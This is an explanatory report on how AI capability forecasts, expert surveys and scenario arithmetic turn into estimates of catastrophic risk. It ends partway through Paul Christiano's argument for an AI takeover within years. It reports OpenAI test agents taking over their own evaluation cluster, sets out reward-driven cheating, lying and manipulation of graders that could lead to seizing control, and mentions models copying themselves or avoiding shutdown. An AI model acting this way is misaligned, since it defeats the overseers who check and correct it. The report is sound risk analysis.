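# How expected AI capabilities shape estimates of catastrophic risk

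## How a forecast of AI capability becomes an estimate of risk

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale. Researchers, professional forecasters, companies and governments have all tried to quantify it. The number is often informally called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

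Most of these estimates concern AI models that nobody has built yet. Forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers do with house fires, so they must judge how capable AI will be and by when, how a system that capable could do great harm, and what safeguards stand in the way. Two people can agree entirely on the capability forecast and still reach very different estimates of risk.

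### How able, and by when

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether its developer has released it or uses it only in-house. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, summarising documents and answering scientific questions.

The danger a model poses depends partly on how people run it. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent acts on its own. The software around the model, called agent scaffolding, lets it use tools and work through many steps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the added risk mainly to people having less chance to step in before a failure does damage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers that ran their own evaluation, which the same model could not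 have done through a chat window alone. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) compares this episode to the early course of an AI takeover. So *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole system, including tools and scaffolding, as the thing to assess.

A widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that shows the success rate falling as tasks get longer. The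 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. GPT-5 would probably spend less time on such tasks, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. The 50% is an average, and success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Long time horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving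 rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

A doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Forecasters can combine a doubling time with a time horizon to estimate when an agent will reach a given level. If an agent starts at GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, after 25 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that will take 43 months. Reaching tasks that take a working year would take 39 months at the four-month doubling time.

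The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used this kind of reasoning to date the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028. The target time horizon is the weak part of this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. They now prefer to extrapolate productivity uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers.

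A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score so that it doesn't depend on one kind of task. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI), METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index in its November 2026 study of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and found that progress there since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from a single jump, but the unreleased internal models rule this out.

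Days after the study appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast is conditional because it covers only the case without such a slowdown. If governments or companies do substantially slow development, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

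### From capability to harm

Even a very high score on a capability test doesn't give the probability of a disaster. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Harm occurs only when someone with a motive uses a capable system, when the system is used against a vulnerable target, or when a task it is doing goes wrong. To estimate risk, a forecaster has to describe how the capability would lead to harm.

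Most paths to an AI catastrophe involve misuse, loss of control or accidents. In misuse, people use a model for a harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Accidents can happen without malice or disobedience, when a system makes mistakes in a setting where they do serious harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with proven forecasting records). Asked how a serious AI disaster would most likely happen, the panel most commonly answered cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

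After writing out a path to harm, an analyst can quantify it. One method that Jackson and colleagues describe breaks a misuse scenario into how often someone tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed at every step, and how much damage follows. The analyst sets a baseline from historical data, then asks experts how much AI changes each part. In cyberattacks, AI can change all three at once by enabling less skilled attackers, letting each one attack more often, improving the odds at each step and increasing the damage.

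Small improvements at each step of an attack can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it works about 6% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 70%, the attack works 24% of the time, about four times as often. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Most current risk models make the same assumption, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that does one step well will probably do the others well too, and in that case multiplying the probabilities underestimates the attack's chance of success.

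A scenario with five steps that each look 80% likely has only a 33% chance of coming true in full. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a related complaint from sceptics of detailed AI scenarios, that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The complaint applies to any single scenario, but less to an estimate that combines many, since only one has to happen to cause a catastrophe. Even a combined estimate is incomplete, though, because nobody has a full list of scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many harms from frontier AI have been neither observed nor anticipated, so no analyst has assigned them a probability. It proposes that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and loss, much as American insurers already price hypothetical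 terrorist attacks.

Safeguards can block a path to catastrophe at any point. Developers can train a model to refuse, monitor what agents do, or keep a dangerous model in-house, and governments can limit the pace of development. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how much these safeguards reduce the risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which companies go from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top experts at full speed, taking a year and a half, and the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Independent assessors with access to the companies, together with a legal limit on the risk each company may run, lower that chance to about 40%. The same AI arrives in both cases, so the safeguards account for the whole difference. The numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain.

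### Adding up over capability levels

Since nobody knows how able AI will become, a complete estimate has to cover every level it might reach. The forecaster picks a period, divides the possible outcomes at the end of it into levels that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and adds up:

P(C) = P(L₁) × P(C | L₁) + P(L₂) × P(C | L₂) + … + P(Lₙ) × P(C | Lₙ)

P means "the probability of", C is the catastrophe the forecaster has chosen to estimate, and L₁ to Lₙ are the n capability levels. The bar means "given", so P(C | L₁) is the probability of catastrophe if AI reaches the first level and goes no further in that period. The first term in each pair, such as P(L₁), is the capability forecast. The second, such as P(C | L₁), is a conditional forecast that accounts for the routes to harm and the safeguards against them.

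Invented figures show how the sum behaves.

| Level AI reaches | Probability of the level | Probability of catastrophe at that level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful assistant | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Does most expert work under human direction | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Outperforms the best experts at nearly everything | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.53% |

The least likely capability level accounts for about four-fifths of the total risk. If new evidence of fast progress changes the probabilities of the levels to 20%, 40% and 40%, the total rises to 4.42%, even though the estimated danger at each level stays the same. A forecaster who keeps the original probabilities but expects safeguards to halve the danger at the top level gets 1.53%. People who disagree about the total often disagree only about how likely the levels are, or only about how dangerous they are.

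In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The danger at a given level of capability therefore depends on how quickly AI reached it.

Gan's model treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that rises with AI capability. Part of the hazard comes from operating a system of a given capability, and this risk accumulates every month the system runs. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. In this model, a slower pace leaves the risk from the advances unchanged and adds months of exposure, so delay helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI systems safer.

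Monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. At 1% a month, H reaches 0.12 after a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The 75% in the AI Futures Project's example corresponds to an H of about 1.39, or nearly 8% a month if the risk is spread evenly over eighteen months. In one of Gan's scenarios, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But Gan calibrated the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the 8% depends on guesses.

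Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply that objection to all estimates of existential risk from AI. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, come from no validated model or method. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Within the sum, they mostly dispute the probability of catastrophe at each capability level, since the capability forecasts are at least based on measurements.

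### What counts as a catastrophe

C has not yet been defined, and forecasters define it very differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe must at least specify the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. Public statements rarely include all of these.

Definitions of catastrophic risk range from a serious industrial accident to human extinction. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk, uses a definition near the low end of that range. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, uses one somewhere in the middle. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) addresses the most severe outcome in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, where he puts the chance that "we all die" because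 of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

| Who uses the definition | What counts |
|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| A forecasting study of biological risk | An epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people |
| *Prioritizing risks from AI* | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
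| Forecasting Research Institute, main question | Deaths, within five years, of over a tenth of humanity |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover |
| Gan | Irreversible loss of human control over AI |
| Irving | Everyone dies |

The choice of definition can matter more than any disagreement about AI. In one Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that the smaller event, which requires at least 50 deaths, would happen by 2050, and a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by then even if AI progress is rapid. Any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 50 people, so the first definition includes the second. AI takeover can't be ranked this way, because AI systems could seize control and leave most people alive, and an engineered epidemic could kill hundreds of millions while humans stay in charge.

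Similar risk estimates can mean different things. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Irving also gives 50%, but Christiano's figure assumes a condition he hopes will not hold, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's estimate for the next year alone is about 10%, so the size of an estimate does not by itself show how worried a person is.

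Forecasters who estimate the risk of the same event still interpret the capability trend in three ways. Some expect rapid progress to end in loss of control within a few years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that this fear had intensified after METR's study of Anthropic. Others expect change slow enough for society to manage. Still others would judge the risk as models reach capability thresholds set in advance. These forecasters disagree on five factual questions: whether test scores predict real work, how much agent scaffolding adds to capability, whether AI-assisted research will keep speeding up progress, how much stronger models would help people cause mass harm, and whether more capable agents are more likely to act against instructions.

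## What experts and forecasters estimate at different levels of capability

Most people who publish an estimate of AI risk give only the total, so there are few figures to put into the sum over capability levels. The best come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute surveys the same people every month for three years, so it can track how their forecasts change as AI improves. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and the institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

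In the panel's ninth survey (Wave 9, 19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe. As in the institute's main question, a global catastrophe means the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The panellists gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

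### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), who used the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise them roughly like this:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
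| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research in months or even days |
| Physical work | Unloads the dishwasher in some homes | Does the dishes as fast as a person, drives anywhere a person can | Helps in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if an AI system can use it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. It counts even if hardly anyone uses it, because regulation or the difficulty of reorganising work could delay adoption for years.

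The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert's answers for the slow and rapid scenarios. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median answers without assuming a scenario.

| AI catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 |
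| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The institute's headline finding was that rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is about twelve. The factor is probably smaller for the later dates because the scenarios specify what happens only up to 2030. If progress is slow until then, very capable AI could still arrive in the 2030s or 2040s and bring some of the risk with it.

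Under rapid progress, the median estimates work out to about 0.2 percentage points of risk a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. The typical expert therefore seems to expect a low risk that lasts for decades, rather than a spike when AI overtakes the best humans.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute then calculated the share of the total risk that each panellist attributed to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. The shares varied partly because panellists differed over what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share wrote that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. If terrorists planned an engineered pandemic with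 a chatbot's help, some panellists would call it an AI catastrophe and others a biological one.

Most forecasters think the institute's smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) is likely. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both estimated that, if such an event happens, there is an even chance it comes by 2035 and a one-in-four chance it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

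These smaller events are useful because people can observe them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that the usual way to test a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, doesn't work well for human extinction, but that smaller losses of life or money may provide some information about larger ones. It is uncertain how much can be learned from them. Some LEAP panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If so, a bad accident might make the worst outcome less likely.

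Experts give much higher estimates when the definition of catastrophe is broader and the threshold for harm is lower. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts surveyed for *Prioritizing risks from AI*, where a million deaths is enough to count as a catastrophe, thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause one if nobody acts over the next five years. Five types remained above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Individual insiders can also give higher estimates than the LEAP median, even for a much worse outcome. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

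### When AI arrives against what it would do

The LEAP figures can go straight into the sum over capability levels. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and treat the medians as if they were averages. Both simplifications are crude, but they keep the arithmetic short. A forecaster who accepts the panel's 2050 figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

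If the same forecaster raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the total becomes:

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%

Tripling the chance of rapid progress doesn't even double the risk, and being certain of it would only bring the total to 5%. Now go back to a 20% chance of rapid progress, but suppose that the danger in that world is 50%, as in Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover on the fastest path:

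0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%

This only illustrates size, because a takeover is a different event from the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Still, it shows that disagreement about what capable AI would do can matter more than disagreement about when it will arrive.

It also helps explain why the same capability news alarms some people but not others. Moving from a 20% to a 60% chance of rapid progress adds 1.6 percentage points of risk for a forecaster who shares the median expert's view of the danger, but nearly 20 points for one who thinks the danger is 50% if progress is rapid.

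Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in economic forecasts, and they measured it. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The participants forecast quantities such as US economic growth, both overall and under each AI scenario, and for some questions they gave a low and a high estimate as well as a best guess. The researchers turned each economist's answers into a probability distribution, pooled the distributions, and split the total spread using a standard identity:

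Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is the outcome, such as growth in 2030, and S is the AI scenario. Var is the variance, or spread, and E is the average. The first term on the right is the spread that remains once the scenario is known, averaged over the scenarios. The second is how much the expected outcome varies between scenarios. Karger and colleagues then split both terms into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists.

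| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

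Economists' disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounts for over fifty times as much of the spread in their estimates as their disagreement about how fast AI will improve (bottom row). The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that the dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics".

This result arises partly because these economists' forecasts change little between scenarios. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% a year up to 2030 if AI progress is slow and 3.3% if it is rapid. With forecasts this similar, disagreement over which scenario will happen can't produce much spread. Catastrophe forecasts differ fivefold or more between scenarios, so the timing of AI progress should matter more for them than for growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both pictured rapid progress may have imagined rather different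 AI, so some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about capability. Based on the forecasters' written reasons, they think this effect is small.

An older project looked at the same question for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse that civilisation would not recover from. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "concerned" experts, who thought the risk from AI was high, and 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts), who thought it was low. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued, online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

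At the end, the concerned group's median was a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2100, down from 25%. The sceptics' median was 0.12%, up from 0.10%. But the two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group).

The two groups disagreed partly about what comes after that point. The concerned group thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while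 the concerned group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a cleverer species, arrived.

The groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They still disagreed about capability, since the sceptics expected AI far beyond human ability to take much longer. In the 2023 result, the groups' risk estimates differed more than a hundredfold even though they agreed on one very demanding milestone, but that doesn't show that timing is unimportant.

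The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. But the sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. The OpenAI agents that took over their own evaluation cluster in July 2026 come close to what they had in mind, but nobody has published a new round with the same people.

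### Timelines, and a record of guessing too low

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports LEAP's latest timelines, which come from Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026). Panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

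The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Overall, that implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The AI Futures Project forecasts a much earlier date for a superhuman AI researcher, which it says will likely arrive in 2027. That is a narrower milestone, since an AI could do excellent research and still fail at some office jobs or cost too much.

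The same survey asked panellists to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was most of the increase the panel had expected by December.

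Their longer forecast also looks slow. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If it doubled every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours between autumn 2026 and early 2027. The extrapolation could fail, but progress would have to slow down a lot for the experts' median to be right.

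Forecasters have made this mistake before. From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Three years later the Forecasting Research Institute scored their answers to 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both had underestimated AI progress. (They had also expected climate technology to improve more than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about all technology.)

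The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed more about risk than in their short-term forecasts. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The two groups differed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as their beliefs about AI. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

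The estimates also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The 6% is best read as the view of experts who were already interested in catastrophe and stayed to the end.

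If today's panel is still underestimating how capable AI will become, its overall risk estimate is too low as well. But in the worked example, anyone who accepts the panel's view of how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability stays at or below 5% by 2050, however fast AI improves. An estimate near 50% requires a different view of what highly capable AI would do, and the accuracy check on the 2022 tournament provides no evidence about that.

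The survey's timelines also predate recent events, since Wave 9 closed a month before the OpenAI incident and five months before METR's study of Anthropic. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits and gave no new timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. So the panellists who see five times the risk if progress is rapid also expect large gains from it.

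Forecasters have had trouble agreeing on how to measure the pace of AI progress. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI doing AI research would triple that pace. No single benchmark could compare models fairly over several years, so the question relied on an imagined panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. With 18 participants, the pilot mostly tested the questions.

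### How much weight the numbers can bear

People find it hard to state very small probabilities, and the format of the question can affect their answers more than their opinions do. For the 2022 tournament report, the institute also asked the public about extinction. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", alongside examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be much less sensitive to the format. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be very large for an estimate like 0.08%.

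AI researchers' estimates also vary with the wording of the question. In a survey of 2,778 of them, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Waiting won't do much to show whose estimate is better, either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1%. If nothing happens, that favors the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.009, which is practically no evidence. Even if the second forecaster had said 10%, the factor would be only about 1.1. Forecasters can show skill on questions that come up often, as the superforecasters have, but nobody has shown that this skill carries over to one-off events decades away.

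Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that no past event resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent AI closely enough to base a probability on. The comparisons they reject include the extinction of animals, which the concerned group in the 2023 project relied on. In their view, the 0.12% estimate is no better supported than the 20% estimate.

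That objection is weaker against the comparison between scenarios. A panellist who misjudges tiny probabilities by a factor of ten may do so by about the same factor in both scenarios, which would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, but the finding that one scenario is several times more dangerous than the other is probably more reliable than either percentage.

The medians also don't show how far some experts are from the middle. If five hypothetical experts put the danger at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their median is 1% but their average is over 12%. LEAP's experts do differ a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts makes up about half the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty makes up the other half. A government that wants to know what the typical expert thinks should use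 the median, but one that wants to give weight to everyone's view, including the very worried minority, needs the average. The total in the worked example could then be several times higher.

LEAP has no direct estimate of the probability of rapid progress. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, and the institute at first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and still think the candidate has an 80% chance of winning. The institute accepted the point and in December 2025 changed its wording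 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

Wave 9's catastrophe figures don't depend on that question, because panellists gave them for a world where the scenario had already happened. But the correction removes the ready-made probability for weighting those figures into an overall estimate. A rough probability can be worked out backwards from the experts' overall estimates. If slow and rapid progress are again the only possibilities, the median expert's overall estimate of 2% for 2050 is a quarter of the way from the slow estimate of 1% to the rapid estimate of 5%, which implies a 25% chance of rapid progress. The 2030 figures imply 24% and the 2100 figures 38%. Because this calculation leaves out the moderate scenario, it is only a check that the answers are roughly consistent.

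The scenarios themselves also drew criticism. One critic thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while some panellists in 2025 thought AI had already reached that level. When people interpret the same scenario so differently, their answers aren't comparable, even if they appear to be.

A summary can also omit findings from the full report. Good Judgment, the company that organises many of the superforecasters, made that complaint about the institute's blog post on an earlier LEAP survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Wave 9 post is a milder case, as it gives the "fivefold" figure but leaves out the twelvefold gap for 2030.

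The fivefold difference also doesn't measure the effect of speed alone. Rapid progress is more likely if governments leave companies alone and investors keep investing heavily, and those conditions could themselves raise the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts, because people want to know what a change would cause and the forecasts only estimate what tends to accompany it. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily bring the risk to the level that panellists estimated for the slow scenario.

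Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts from AI models on an automated dashboard. On 10 September, the median forecast of four leading models put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the human experts' median, and the individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also asked each model to assume somewhat faster progress than it expected, with the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. Under that assumption, the models' estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

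AI models have earned some credibility as forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest that summer, a difference far from statistically significant. But AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, and the researchers interviewed for the article still rated them below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

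## The case that the next models could bring loss of control within years

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026, by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By contrast, even assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert sees only a 5% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's AI agency and now runs the Alignment Research Center. He gave the lectures in a personal capacity, not for OpenAI. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would do no better than one person fighting the US military.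 He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

### The argument, step by step

Christiano made the case again a week later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published in full. It has five steps:

1. AI companies automate their own research. Better AI then does better research, which produces better AI. With research fully automated, Christiano argues, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design from 2017 behind today's language models. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports this from a statement he made in September.

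2. This produces a vast number of agents that are better and faster than people. According to BetaKit, Christiano told his audience that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Automated research could bring that date forward.

3. Training makes these agents want high scores. Developers reward a model when its work gets a good grade, so it learns whatever earns the grade, which can include cheating, lying and manipulating the people who check. Penalties sometimes teach it to cheat more cleverly. For a sufficiently capable agent, the surest way to a high score may be to seize control of the grading and stop people from taking it back.

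4. A company that sees the danger can't safely stop. If it holds back a very powerful model, Christiano sees "a good chance" that someone steals or leaks the model or the methods for building it. The company would then face a rival with the same technology and would find it much harder to slow down.

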